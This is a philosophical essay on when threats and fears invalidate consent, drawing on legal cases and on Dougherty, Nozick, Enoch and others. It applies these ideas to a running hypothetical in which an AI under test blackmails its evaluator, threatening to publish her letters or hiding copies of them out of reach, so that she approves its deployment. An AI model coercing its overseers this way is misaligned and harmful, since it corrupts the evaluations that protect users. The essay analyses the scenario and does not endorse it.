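Section 75 does not expressly require the complainant's fear to be reasonable, but many American courts have required this. In *State v. Rusk* (1981), Maryland's highest court noted that most states required reasonable grounds for the fear if there had been neither force nor resistance. It then restored the conviction, by four votes to three, because it thought the lower court had wrongly taken the question of reasonableness away from the jury.

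In *People v. Iniguez* (1994), the California Supreme Court required the victim's fear to be both genuine and reasonable, but held that an unreasonable fear was enough if the defendant knew about it and took advantage of it. This exception suggests that the reasonableness rule protects defendants who could not have anticipated the victim's fear. A defendant who knows the victim is afraid does not need that protection.

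English courts consider what the complainant actually chose, and then separately whether the defendant reasonably believed that she had consented. This seems better than pretending that a timid person agreed in order to be fair to a defendant who couldn't have known that she hadn't. A developer could likewise be blameless for relying on an approval and still be wrong to think that the evaluator had given it freely.

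American statutes have also differed on which threats count. *Consent and Coercion* (Ferzan, 2018) cites a 1990 Montana case in which prosecutors accused a high school principal of obtaining sex from a student by threatening to stop her graduating. State law did not recognise this kind of threat. The original Model Penal Code was broader, covering any threat that would overcome the resistance of a woman "of ordinary resolution". A 2017 draft revision kept the phrase for people of either sex, but judged the threat by the circumstances "as that person believes them to be". The draft would protect a person of ordinary courage who was wrong about the facts, but not someone who gave in to a threat that most people would have resisted.

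The draft would be more generous than *Hasan* to an evaluator with a false belief about what the AI can do. But it would still require an explicit or implied threat, so it would not help an evaluator who is afraid only because the AI is powerful. Whether a mistaken fear should undo consent morally is a separate dispute.

### What counts as coercion

Ferzan thinks many arguments about coercion go wrong because people use the word for two different things. One is wrongful pressure, which is a fact about the person who applies it. The other is a choice so constrained that it no longer has its usual effect, which is a fact about the person under pressure. The distinction comes from the legal scholar Mitchell Berman. If Charles threatens to throw eggs at David's house unless David kills someone, Charles has done wrong, but no court would excuse David for the killing. A driver who runs people over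 to escape a falling rock may deserve an excuse even though nobody has threatened her.

Ferzan decides whether a proposal is a threat by comparing it with what the person is entitled to, which can differ from what she expects. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The slave would be better off than usual, but the proposal is still a threat because he had a right not to be beaten. An AI that had been leaking an evaluator's letters every week would likewise be threatening her if it proposed to stop in exchange for her approval.

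Wrongful pressure has consequences even when it is too weak to undermine a choice. Ferzan imagines a teenager, Cameron, whose friend Ferris threatens to flush Cameron's goldfish down the toilet unless Cameron hands over the keys to his father's Ferrari. The father wouldn't excuse Cameron, but Ferris still shouldn't drive the car, because he got the keys by a threat he had no right to make. Kiener and Patterson similarly say that in contract law, someone who obtains a deal by making a threat loses the standing to enforce it.

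On Ferzan's account, however, weak pressure prevents only the person who applied it from relying on the resulting agreement. If a child whines until a parent agrees to buy ice cream, the child ought not to benefit from the whining, but a friend who came along may have a cone. If the pressure is strong enough to undermine the choice, no one may rely on the agreement. So if the AI's threat was weak, the developer could in principle treat the evaluator's approval as permission, as long as the developer was not responsible for the threat. A developer that built the AI would find that condition hard to meet. Ferzan accepts that disagreements about these third-party cases may come down to differing intuitions.

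### Excusing the evaluator and relying on her approval

The philosopher Heidi Hurd, whom Ferzan cites, makes roughly the argument that failed in *Olugboja*. She reasons that if only a severe threat removes responsibility for a crime, only an equally severe threat should invalidate consent, because in both cases the court asks whether the person's choice was autonomous enough. She also worries that a lower standard for consent would let people disown choices that were merely bad.

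Ferzan replies that a person who commits a crime under threat passes the harm on to somebody else, while a person who consents under threat mostly suffers it herself. The law can reasonably expect someone to endure a lot before she harms another person, so a threat too weak to excuse a crime might still be strong enough to invalidate consent.

This works for the cases Ferzan has in mind, but not for the evaluator, whose signature mainly endangers other people. Who is harmed can't be the only reason for the lower standard, or her approval would be hard to set aside, just as her conduct is hard to excuse. The users' safety is a reason to be strict with an evaluator who passes a system she believes is dangerous, but it is equally a reason not to rely on her approval, since setting it aside protects them.

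The perjury case shows that the two judgements are separate. The Court of Appeal excused the young women and Lord Bingham thought it should not have done, but their evidence was false either way. Similarly, an employer might decide that a threat to publish letters did not justify passing a dangerous system, and discipline the evaluator, but it would still have to treat the system as unapproved.

If the same people make both decisions at once, an evaluator who admits she signed out of fear is also confessing to misconduct. This gives her a second reason to keep quiet, so the developer may never learn that it should discount her approval.

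## Why threats invalidate consent

An evaluator who signs to protect her letters has made a choice, quite possibly a sensible one. Courts that refuse to hold people to such choices give reasons that vary by branch of law. Philosophers have looked for a single explanation, and most begin with Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion".

### Threats and offers

Nozick listed six conditions for coercion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out in simplified form. Applied to the evaluator, they are:

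1. The AI aims to keep her from refusing.
2. It communicates something to her.
3. Its message is that, if she refuses, it will do something that makes refusing less attractive to her than approving.
4. She finds the message credible.
5. She does not refuse.
6. Part of her reason is to make the AI less likely to do what it announced.

Only the threat version of her case meets all six conditions. In the warning version, the AI isn't trying to keep her from refusing, and in the reputation version, it has told her nothing. So either her consent is valid in those two versions, or consent can be invalid without coercion in Nozick's sense.

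It can also be hard to tell a threat from an offer. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug can both say "your money or your life", but the company may be making an offer. Nozick's solution was to compare what happens if the other person declines with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The robber is making a threat because people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, and he proposes to make his victim worse off than that. A travel agent is only making an offer, since people who don't buy a holiday normally don't get one.

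"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The slave owner's proposal to skip the daily beating is an offer by the first baseline and a threat by the second. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Nozick settled such conflicts by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should count only when the two baselines conflict. But if they always counted, an employer who threatened to dismiss people for not working would be coercing them, since they would rather have the pay without the work.

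Alan Wertheimer used the moral baseline throughout. He held that a proposal coerces if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman, but a legitimate threat isn't coercion on a view like Wertheimer's. To avoid this result, other philosophers define coercion without moral terms. Kiener notes that they often admit they can't then explain directly when coercion invalidates consent. The moral baseline looks like the better tool for explaining that, however the word "coercion" should be used.

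Judged against a moral baseline, some apparent offers also count as threats. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute islander a job at starvation wages while stopping anyone on the island from building a boat. The job is better than nothing, but the employer is the reason the islander has no other option. (Zimmerman thought he could explain this without moral terms.) An AI that locked an evaluator out of her own files, then offered to restore her access in return for her approval, would be in much the same position as the employer.

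### Explanations that fail

Dougherty tests several explanations of why threats invalidate consent against small cases, most of them about consent to a pinch. The first is that a threat makes consent less voluntary. His counterexample is a club owner who lets in an unwanted guest to avoid either a boycott or false rumours. The owner's consent is equally voluntary in both cases, but only the threat of rumours invalidates it.

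Dougherty uses the same pair of cases against Heidi Hurd's view that duress invalidates consent by excusing the victim from responsibility for giving it. The club owner is responsible for his choice in both cases. Dougherty thinks a person who sets off a fire alarm because somebody will otherwise smash her foot is also responsible for what she did, even though the threat justifies it or at least makes it less bad.

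Dougherty's warning and reputation cases count against the view that threats invalidate consent because the threatener is trying to control the victim. In the first, a man means well when he warns a woman that he will lose control and smash her glasses unless she lets him pinch her. In the second, a man has a reputation for smashing glasses but may not intend anything. If the woman agrees to a pinch only to save her glasses, her consent is invalid in both cases.

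A threat can also invalidate consent when the penalty would not violate the rights of the person who consents. In the case Dougherty calls Distant Bomb, a terrorist will set off a bomb in a city centre unless a farmer lets the terrorist pinch him. The explosion would wrong the people in the city, not the farmer, but the farmer is entitled to decide who may pinch him without other people's lives depending on his answer. An evaluator would be in the farmer's position if an AI threatened to publish a colleague's letters instead of her own.

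The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil explains all these cases by saying that the victim lacks an option she is entitled to. The woman should be able to both refuse the pinch and keep her glasses. Dougherty builds on this idea, but thinks it invalidates too much consent when a third party makes the threat.

### The Complaint Principle

Dougherty's own explanation is that someone who gets consent through a threat can't use it to answer the victim's complaint. Suppose a bully threatens to smash his victim's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and she agrees. When she complains about the pinch, he answers that she consented, which would normally settle the matter. But she can reply that he wronged her to get her consent, so he can't now use it against her and her complaint still stands.

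Dougherty revises his principle several times to deal with awkward cases. In its final form, the Complaint Principle makes consent invalid, unless an exception applies, if:

- the person consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on refusal;
- she has a legitimate complaint against someone for making that penalty depend on her refusal; and
- her complaint concerns the way the penalty changes her incentives for refusing.

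The first condition requires the penalty to make a difference. Suppose a woman has decided to let her sister use the spare room, and a villain then threatens to punish her if she changes her mind. If she would have kept to her decision anyway, her sister may still use the room. This condition is more demanding than the rule in *Barton v Armstrong*, under which a threat could invalidate an evaluator's approval even if she would have given it anyway.

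The second condition is about the link between the penalty and the refusal, so it can apply even when the penalty would be permissible by itself. Dougherty imagines a politician who has sent a racist email. The recipient may publish it, because the public has an interest in knowing. But he may not use the threat of publishing it to get to see the politician naked. Dougherty is sure the politician has a complaint about this threat, but admits he can't fully explain why.

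A freelance evaluator has no right to more work from a developer. But if the developer threatens to stop hiring her unless she gives a favourable verdict, she could reasonably complain that it is supposed to be paying for an honest one. Her consent could then be morally invalid even if a court would not find duress.

A threat invalidates consent even when the person making it has a good justification. In another of Dougherty's cases, a gangster will kill a man unless the man gets into a club's VIP area by threatening to smash the club's windows. The man is right to save his life, but the club owner still has a complaint, and the owner's consent is still invalid.

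The third condition excludes wrongs that have nothing to do with incentives. Suppose the club owner's spouse threatens the boycott and the threat humiliates him in front of others, or a customer threatens it after promising never to make such threats. The owner has a grievance in both cases, but not about having to choose between the guest and the money, so his consent is valid.

Dougherty acknowledges that the principle relies on a separate account of which threats wrong people. That isn't circular, because whether it is wrong to threaten someone's glasses is a different question from whether her consent permits a pinch. But it means the principle can't settle disputes about whether a threat was legitimate, which are often the hard cases.

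### Weak threats

Wertheimer's account and the Restatement both require the victim to have had no reasonable alternative. Dougherty does not. Like Ferzan, he expects more resistance from a person who does wrong under threat than from one who merely consents, and he sees no reason to require any resistance from the latter. In his view, a threatened penalty invalidates consent if the person consented because of it.

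Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, takes the opposite view. He imagines a robber who says "Your money or I mock you!" It would be strange for the victim to claim that the robber had forced him to pay. Millum thinks threats invalidate consent by taking control of the victim's decision, and that mockery doesn't give the robber enough control. He also describes a sixteen-year-old who joined an epilepsy study because his mother would be angry if he didn't. Millum thinks the researchers may rely on the boy's consent unless he has something worse to fear than her anger.

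Dougherty could accept the result in the boy's case without requiring a minimum level of pressure, because a mother is probably entitled to be annoyed. The robber's case is a better test. The victim could have resisted, but it's hard to see why that should let the robber keep the money. Ferzan's goldfish case supports Dougherty here, since even a feeble threat prevents the person who made it from benefiting. A minimum level makes more sense when the recipient is innocent and would otherwise lose a permission because of someone else's trivial threat. *Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin, 2023) reports that Dougherty now argues that consent under minor pressure can be partly valid.

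This dispute doesn't affect the running case, because having one's private letters published is serious. In the threat, warning and reputation versions, the evaluator signs only to avoid publication, publication would violate her rights, and her complaint is about what would happen to her if she refused. So all three meet the conditions of the Complaint Principle, even though the AI meant well in the warning version and never raised the subject in the reputation version.

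The principle needs care when applied to an AI because Dougherty's complaints are against people, who can acknowledge a wrong and apologise for it. If an AI can't wrong anyone, the evaluator has no complaint against it, and the danger to her letters seems more like a natural hazard, which doesn't usually invalidate consent. She could still complain about the developer, which built the system, let it access her letters and then asked for her verdict. That complaint seems strong enough to satisfy the principle, though she would be blaming the developer for a penalty it may not have known about.

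### Threats from a third party

If the developer relies on the signature, the threat comes from a third party. Two of Dougherty's cases show why no simple rule works.

In a case called Crockery Dilemma, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander can't stop him. She asks the bystander to smash the teapot, and the bystander does. She chose under an illegitimate threat, but the bystander hasn't wronged her, so her consent seems valid.

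In a case called Third-Party Acquiescence, a bully threatens to smash someone's glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. The stranger knows that asking is enough to save her glasses, whether or not he pinches her. If he pinches her after she asks, he wrongs her, so her consent is invalid even though he had nothing to do with the threat.

Dougherty separates the cases with an exception to the Complaint Principle, which he calls the Authorization Principle. A person under duress gives valid consent if she sincerely authorises the recipient to act on her behalf in circumstances that the recipient can't control. She is sincere if, given the options open to her, she really wants the recipient to do what she asks. We can check this by imagining that she could control the recipient's actions directly. The woman with the vase would have the bystander smash the teapot, while the woman with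 the glasses would have the stranger keep his hands to himself.

The exception can never help a recipient who made the threat. If the victim could control the bully, she would have him leave her glasses alone. The exception also can't help the man who warns that he will lose his temper. When he gives the warning, he may be unable to prevent the later outburst, but Dougherty counts the violence as within his control if he could stop himself during the outburst.

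Millum instead thinks that every illegitimate threat strong enough to control the victim's decision invalidates her consent, but that a third party may sometimes act on that consent anyway. In his example, someone will beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist can't protect her, and she tells him that she would rather have the tattoo than the beating. Millum thinks the tattooist may go ahead because it is a reasonable decision for the two of them to make together. Dougherty considers a similar answer for the teapot and sees some promise in it, but he expects most people would say that the bystander simply has her consent.

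In *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Gerver (2021) instead treats consent as valid if the recipient gives the victim every option he owes her, and none that reduces her autonomy and that he has a duty not to offer. Bajaj and Tomlin point out a strange consequence. If a woman has to agree to something to escape a threat, and the recipient promises not to act on her agreement, he has offered her everything he should. Her consent then seems valid, but only as long as he doesn't use it.

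### Consent to one thing rather than another

Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that people always consent to one thing rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. For example, a man hires a bodyguard because a thug has threatened to beat him. He consents to paying the bodyguard rather than facing the thug unprotected, but not to paying rather than living without the threat.

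The relevant comparison depends on what the man was entitled to and from whom. The thug owed him a life without the threat, so the man could sue him for the bodyguard's fee, and the thug couldn't reply that the man had agreed to pay it. The bodyguard didn't owe him that, and has earned the money. If the thug had demanded the money for himself, the man would have consented to paying rather than being beaten, but between him and the thug, paying should be compared with not being threatened at all.

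The account is especially good at explaining why the recipient's identity matters. Enoch imagines a text message that threatens a man with a beating unless he pays "that anonymous guy standing over there". The man agrees to the same thing whether the stranger is the thug who sent the message or an unconnected passer-by, but only the passer-by could have a valid claim to the money.

The passer-by case is also the least secure part of the account. Enoch thinks the payment is valid if the passer-by knows nothing about the threat. If the passer-by does know, he should take the money only to keep the victim safe, and return it once the danger is over. If he is working with the thug, the victim's consent is no more valid than if the thug had taken the money himself. Enoch admits that his intuitions are less firm about the innocent passer-by than about the bodyguard. He agrees that a passer-by who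 still has the money when he learns the truth should give it back, but denies that this makes the original consent invalid. Millum, discussing a similar case, draws the simpler conclusion that the money was never validly transferred.

Enoch's most useful case for AI evaluations is a borderline one that he mentions in a note. A thug's threats are good for a bodyguard's business, so the bodyguard makes little effort to stop them, though he isn't working with the thug. Enoch thinks consent might be partly valid in such cases. A developer whose AI frightens evaluators into approving it would have a weaker claim to valid consent than the bodyguard, because the bodyguard didn't create the thug. An evaluator seems entitled, as against the developer, to refuse approval without being punished by the developer's own product. If so, the relevant question is whether she consented to signing rather than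 refusing safely, and she never did.

Enoch's account depends entirely on what developers owe evaluators, which he doesn't say. A developer might argue that it owes an evaluator only reasonable precautions and took them. If so, the threat would be part of the background, as the thug's threat is for the bodyguard, and her consent would be valid. This defence carries less weight under Dougherty's principle, because it depends on whether she has a complaint against anyone, not just the recipient of her consent.

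### Partly valid consent

Bajaj and Tomlin think that Dougherty and Gerver reach the right conclusions about what recipients may do, but describe the situations badly. In one of their central cases, a man threatens to kill a woman unless she has sex with another man. In the other, he threatens to kill her unless she agrees to the sex, and agreeing is enough to save her. The other man knows about the threat in both cases. Bajaj and Tomlin accept that he may have sex with her in the first case if she consents, since that will save her life, but not in the second. They reject the idea that her consent in the first case is fully valid. That would mean that the threat had forced her into fully consensual sex, which they find insulting as well as false.

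They propose that severe coercion leaves consent at most partly valid. Partly valid consent weakens the recipient's duty without removing it, so he also needs a strong independent reason to act. Saving her life is such a reason, but it would not be enough if she refused. Because some of the duty remains, he wrongs her even when he does the right thing, and he ought to regret it.

Bajaj and Tomlin also object to Dougherty's demand for a sincere request. In ordinary life, people can consent to something without wanting it to happen. If a visitor asks to come in and the householder says coldly "If you must", the visitor may come in. They see no reason why consent should require a desire when a third party is making threats. On their view, a request matters because it gives the recipient a reason to help. If the woman with the teapot has no preference between it and the vase, the bystander may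 smash the teapot when she asks him to, but he shouldn't when she says only that he can if he likes. They admit that intuitions about this may differ.

The main problem with their view is that even a blameless helper wrongs the person he helps. Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, had already argued against this conclusion using Millum's tattooist. The woman couldn't justifiably resent the tattooist or demand an apology, because he did as she asked and had no better way to help. Kiener concludes that coercion invalidates consent when someone uses it to obtain that consent, but not when it merely motivates the consent.

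Kiener seems right about the tattoo, and Bajaj and Tomlin seem right that "fully consensual" is a terrible description of their case. The two verdicts are hard to combine in one theory unless what remains of the duty depends on what the victim had to give up. *Vaccine mandates impair voluntariness, even if consent-receivers do not* makes a more modest point that both sides could accept. Even if a mandate leaves a patient's consent to her doctor valid, the state or employer that imposed it may still have wronged her.

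Bajaj and Tomlin also consider the objection that their view takes control away from the victim, since she can't give permission and also ensure that the helper doesn't wrong her. They reply that she gains a different option, which is to permit the act even though he still wrongs her. An evaluator might well want that option, because she could let the developer proceed for now without pretending that her approval was free.

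### Approving in order to placate an AI

Whether a frightened evaluator sincerely authorises deployment depends first on what would satisfy the AI. Suppose it will leave her letters alone once she has signed, whatever the developer does next. Then, like the woman who asks a stranger to pinch her, she appears to request something she doesn't want. If she could decide what the developer did, she would have it ignore the form and keep the AI in its test environment, so she hasn't sincerely authorised deployment.

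Enoch would probably reach the same conclusion about a developer that knew about the threat, because the evaluator would be entitled to have the developer ignore her signature. Bajaj and Tomlin would add that deploying the AI does not benefit her, so the developer lacks the kind of reason that could outweigh what remains of its duty to her.

Now suppose that the AI will publish the letters unless the developer actually connects it to customers' systems. This case is closer to the teapot case. The evaluator may want the developer to go ahead, all things considered. But the Authorization Principle applies only if the recipient can't control the circumstances, and the developer probably can. It could delete the AI's copies of the letters, cut off its access or shut it down. If the evaluator could direct the developer's actions, she would have it do one of those things, and then she would give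 her honest verdict. So her request isn't a sincere authorisation, just as an agreement with the bully himself wouldn't be.

A developer that doesn't know about the threat can't act on it. Dougherty's teapot case doesn't cover this situation, because the bystander there knows everything. The most natural reading is that the developer's ignorance affects whether it is to blame, not whether the evaluator authorised anything. She would still have preferred the developer to protect her letters. It would be odd if a developer could gain her authorisation by failing to find out that its own system was threatening her.

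In the remaining case, the developer has tried everything else, but the AI has put copies of the letters out of reach and only deployment will stop it from publishing them. If the evaluator asks the developer to go ahead, she may be sincerely authorising deployment, and on Dougherty's account her consent would then be valid. But her consent would cover only the developer's duties to her. Its customers would not have agreed to be exposed to an AI that had just used blackmail to get into their systems, and keeping one person's letters private is a poor reason to expose them. Nor would her sincerity be evidence that the AI was aligned, since she would be asking for deployment only because she feared publication more.

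## Threats that exist only in the evaluator's mind

An evaluator who signs to protect her letters may be wrong about the danger, as in the false-belief version of her case, or unable to tell how likely it is, as in the bare-power version. Dougherty (2020) considers when such fears invalidate consent.

### The Subjective Principle

His answer is the Subjective Principle. It makes a person's consent invalid if:

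1. she believes, or has some credence, that she would suffer a penalty for refusing;
2. the penalty would be illegitimate; and
3. her belief or credence causes her to consent.

A credence is a degree of confidence, so someone who sees a one-in-five chance of a penalty has a credence of 0.2. The conditions don't require the penalty to be real, and they don't refer to the recipient. Consent can also fail in other ways, since a person who satisfies none of the conditions might still lack the information or mental capacity that valid consent requires.

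The principle easily explains bluffs. It also covers a threat that the threatener means but couldn't carry out, perhaps because a bystander would step in. In a case that Dougherty takes from Wertheimer, a man threatens to spin the cylinder of a gun containing one bullet and fire it at his victim unless she consents. If the gun has six chambers, she would probably survive a refusal, but her consent is plainly invalid. Other threateners are deliberately vague, which lets them deny the threat later. A victim who can't work out the odds will tend to comply to be safe. Dougherty adds that some threateners don't know themselves whether they mean to threaten.

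Dougherty's argument for the principle starts from each person's authority over her own body and property. A person can relax the protection her rights give her, but only of her own free will. A legitimate penalty is one of the circumstances in which she decides, as a disease would be. An illegitimate penalty makes her choice unfree, and it can do so even if it is imaginary. If someone forces a man to dance at gunpoint, the man is equally coerced whether or not the gun is loaded. So the validity of consent depends on what the person giving it thinks she faces.

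### Testing the conditions

Without the second condition, any penalty would invalidate consent. Dougherty imagines a coach who threatens to drop a player from the team for refusing a steroids test. The coach is entitled to do that, so the player's consent to the test is valid even though the threat produced it. The consent is still valid if a reputable source has misled the player into thinking the coach lacks this authority. People therefore can't always tell whether their consent is valid when they give it.

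This treats factual mistakes very differently from moral ones. An evaluator's consent is invalid if she signs because she wrongly expects the AI to publish her letters, but valid if she signs because she correctly expects the developer to give the next test to a colleague and wrongly considers that an outrage. This difference is awkward for an argument based on how things seem to her, since she may feel equally trapped in both cases. Dougherty's best reply is probably that she has to live with legitimate penalties whether or not she recognises them as legitimate. That seems right about the steroids test, but it means that her point of view determines less than the principle's name suggests.

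The third condition, like one in the Complaint Principle, excludes fear that has no effect on the decision to consent. Suppose someone invites their father to stay for a holiday because they want his company, despite his antisocial habits. The father becomes paranoid that his host will back out, and threatens to destroy the host's childhood possessions if that happens. The threat upsets the host, who still wants him there for his company, so he isn't trespassing when he arrives. The same would be true if the threat had come from the host's sister, who was trying to avoid having him herself. Similarly, an evaluator can be frightened of an AI and still validly approve it, as long as she doesn't sign out of fear.

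Dougherty considers adding a fourth condition, that her evidence must support her fear. Anxious people overestimate risks, and it can seem unfair for the recipient to suffer for their mistake. He is sympathetic to the condition and says he has no strong objection to it, but he decides against it. In his example, the recipient sees that the person consenting is terrified of a violent attack, and knows that there will be no attack and that she has no evidence for expecting one. The recipient can't justify going ahead by saying that the mistake is hers. This is convincing when the recipient has noticed the fear, and the California court in *Iniguez* made the same exception for defendants who knowingly took advantage of an unreasonable fear. But the example doesn't show that an unfounded fear invalidates consent when the recipient is unaware of it.

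In another respect, the Subjective Principle is too broad. In Gerver's 2026 book *Consent Under Pressure*, a soldier orders a refugee at gunpoint to leave the country, and the refugee agrees to let an aid worker smuggle him out. His consent to the aid worker's help seems valid. Yet he agrees because he believes that refusing it would leave him facing the soldier's gun, which would wrong him. Dougherty's earlier paper makes an exception for sincere authorisations given under duress from a third party, and the Subjective Principle needs the same exception. That exception wouldn't make an evaluator's approval valid if she wrongly thinks that only deployment will save her letters, because the developer could correct her mistake.

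### Blaming the recipient's conduct

Many people will feel that consent is valid unless the recipient did something to invalidate it. Dougherty tests several principles of this kind, each of which adds to his three conditions.

The Intention Principle requires that the recipient caused the fear, or left it uncorrected, because he wanted the other person to feel it. This reflects the thought, often associated with Kant, that coercion is wrong because it turns people into tools. Dougherty's counterexamples are recipients who don't realise how frightening they are. A violent husband may see himself as a decent man who is occasionally provoked, and so fail to notice that his wife agrees to things because she fears him. A boss who offers an employee an undeserved benefit in return for sex may see this as a simple offer, since refusing would leave the employee no worse off. But the employee can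 infer that a boss who breaks the company's rules for sex might also break them to retaliate. Neither recipient intends the fear, but the consent is still invalid.

The Causation Principle drops the intention requirement and requires only that the recipient caused the fear or failed to prevent it. The Wronging Principle instead requires that the recipient wronged the person through his part in her becoming afraid. It applies the philosopher David Owens's account, on which duress invalidates consent when the recipient wrongs someone in the course of getting it.

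Dougherty argues against the Wronging Principle with a story about a breadmaker. Leo emails a new roommate, Ally, asking to use Ally's breadmaker while Ally is away on a meditation retreat. Ally replies while leaving for the retreat and can't be contacted until it ends. In the reply, Ally explains that they don't generally like other people using their things, but were bullied for refusing a similar request in their last apartment and are agreeing to avoid a repeat. This surprises Leo, who has behaved perfectly towards Ally and can no longer offer any reassurance. Dougherty says that Leo hasn't wronged Ally but doesn't have Ally's valid consent either.

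A defender of the Causation Principle might say that Leo caused the fear by asking. Dougherty replies that the consent would be just as invalid if Ally had sent the email unprompted. The defender might then say Leo could have reassured Ally earlier. But a recipient could nearly always have done something, so a condition that loose would exclude almost nobody.

He supports the point with an example in which Jones of Llandysul, whom you have never met, writes to invite you to lecture at an invitation-only conference and sleep in Jones's guest room. Later in the letter, you learn that Jones is inviting you only out of fear that you will otherwise spread malicious lies about the conference. Someone has evidently been impersonating you. You don't have Jones's valid consent to attend or to stay in the house. Although you could have flown to Wales last year and shown Jones how gentle you are, it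 is hard to believe that your failure to do so makes the consent invalid.

Both stories are also compatible with a different theory, which concerns the recipient's conduct. Kiener imagines a man who receives a stranger's online banking password, along with a video of the stranger writing it down at gunpoint. The stranger has already escaped, and the man has no way to make contact. Kiener argues that logging on would itself be the wrong that invalidates the consent, because the man could spare the victim further harm by leaving the account alone. Leo could likewise leave the breadmaker alone. Kiener built this account for real coercion, so applying it to Ally, whom nobody is threatening, stretches it. It also applies only because Ally's email mentions the fear. If Ally had just written "sure, go ahead", Leo would have had no reason to hold back. Kiener's account would then probably treat the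 consent as valid, while Dougherty's would not.

### What the recipient could have known

In both stories, the recipient reads about the fear before acting, and perhaps that is what matters. Under the Specific Evidence Principle, frightened consent would be invalid only when the recipient has some particular sign of the fear, such as the other person looking scared or having no other apparent reason to agree.

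Dougherty gives two arguments for this principle, both extending other philosophers' work. The first builds on Renée Bolinger's argument that consent helps people manage risk. A patient who knows the dangers of an operation and agrees to it takes responsibility for them, which frees the surgeon to act. Consent can do this only if the surgeon can observe it, so Bolinger concludes that consent consists in outward behaviour. Dougherty points out that invalid consent wouldn't free the surgeon either, so by the same reasoning the surgeon should also be able to observe whether the consent is valid.

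Dougherty's other argument starts from Michael Zimmerman's view that people's obligations depend on their evidence. Someone who lights a gas stove in perfect condition does nothing wrong, even if a freak leak kills a neighbour. Zimmerman concludes that the neighbour's rights depend on that person's evidence too. Zimmerman doesn't discuss consent, but Dougherty applies the idea to it. There is always a tiny chance that someone is agreeing out of fear, and perhaps the person receiving consent may take that chance unless something about the occasion suggests it is higher than usual.

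Dougherty's main counterexample is a real case. Victor Burnham threatened Rebecca Burnham with violence unless she flagged down passing motorists and solicited sex from them. Dougherty supposes that she hid her fear so well that a motorist had no reason to suspect it. The motorist's ignorance would excuse him from blame, but it wouldn't make her consent valid. Dougherty adds that a minor's consent to sex is invalid even if the other person believed a fake passport good enough to fool an immigration official.

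The Generic Evidence Principle would count the ordinary background chance that consent comes from fear as evidence the recipient has. It draws on Jeff McMahan's view that people wrong others only when they are responsible for the harm. On this view, a careful driver who loses control in a freak accident is responsible, because drivers know that driving is slightly dangerous, but someone who unknowingly sets off a bomb by using a phone that a villain has tampered with is not. Since everyone has evidence that any consent might come from fear, this principle gives the same verdicts as Dougherty's own principle and differs only on why the consent is invalid.

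He thinks the recipient's evidence is no part of the reason, and compares the case to taking the wrong jacket home from a party. You leave your distinctively worn, electric blue leather jacket on the pile, another guest happens to leave an identical one, and you go home in theirs. You find out only when you discover the guest's wallet in a pocket. You aren't to blame, but you have still infringed the guest's property right, and you are responsible for returning the jacket. The natural explanation is that the jacket belongs to the guest, regardless of your evidence.

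### The innocent recipient

Dougherty admits that his principle involves "riding roughshod over the consent-receiver". People need consent to act, and they can usually rely only on what others say and do. Under the Subjective Principle, someone can ask politely, get a clear yes, have no reason for doubt, and still violate the other person's right by acting on that yes. If the other person's fear was also groundless, nobody had done anything wrong before then. It seems harsh for the recipient to lose permission because of a mistake only the other person could have corrected.

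Dougherty answers by separating two functions of a right. One is to guide the person who must respect it, and a recipient of consent who sees no sign of the other person's fear can't be faulted for failing to notice it. The other is to settle who has been a victim, and Rebecca Burnham was a victim whatever the motorist knew. In a footnote, he quotes Jonathan Quong's argument that a right to control one's body would offer less control if other people's reasonable mistakes could take the right away.

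This answer works well for Burnham, but less well for someone whose fear is groundless. In Dougherty's examples of groundless fear, such as the terrified person and Ally, the recipient knows about the fear. In the Burnham case the recipient may know nothing, but the danger is real and someone is deliberately creating it. The objection is strongest when the fear is groundless and the recipient neither caused it nor could have detected it, and none of Dougherty's cases is like that. The man who dances in front of an unloaded gun isn't an example, because a gunman causes his fear. A fear that nobody has caused is arguably closer to the disease, which Dougherty counts as part of the landscape.

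The jacket example doesn't settle the question either, because its owner can prove ownership with a wallet and giving it back is little trouble. Someone with a hidden fear has no comparable way to prove it, and people who relied on a yes often can't undo what they did. In contract law, Kiener and Patterson would presumably hold the frightened party to her agreement, because nobody had put improper pressure on her.

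*Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) argues that people act permissibly on consent only if they recognise that the other person has given it. This view gives the recipient's point of view more weight, but it does so by adding a requirement for the recipient to meet. It doesn't imply that sincerely believing one has consent is enough.

A developer is rarely as innocent as Leo. In the bare-power version of the evaluator's case, the developer built the system that frightens her and let it access her letters, which satisfies the Causation Principle and probably the Wronging Principle too. In the false-belief version, the developer's innocence depends on where the belief came from. If the AI's behaviour during testing gave her the idea, the developer contributed to it. If she got it from a film and told nobody, the developer is about as innocent as a recipient of consent can be, and it is hard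 to be confident that her consent is invalid.

### Very small fears

By allowing any credence to count, the Subjective Principle raises a problem about unlikely penalties. Suppose that blocking the AI's wider access is worth $m$ to the evaluator, leaving retaliation aside. Retaliation would cost her $L$, and her credence in it is $p$. If she weighs these amounts like a careful gambler, fear tips her towards signing when

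$$pL > m, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{m}{L}.$$

If losing her privacy would be 150 times as bad for an evaluator as approving a doubtful system, believing there is a 1 per cent chance that she will lose it if she refuses is enough to make her approve. She would have refused without that belief, so it causes her approval, and the approval is invalid.

That verdict can't be dismissed just because 1 per cent is small. If Wertheimer's gunman had a revolver with one bullet in a hundred chambers, his victim's consent would still be worthless. But suppose a man is inclined not to lend his neighbour a ladder, and changes his mind because he sees a 1 per cent chance that the neighbour would scratch his car out of spite. It would be very odd to tell the neighbour, who is peaceful, that he has taken the ladder without permission. The Subjective Principle treats the two cases alike,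 even though much more is at stake with the revolver and the gunman deliberately created the risk, while the neighbour did nothing.

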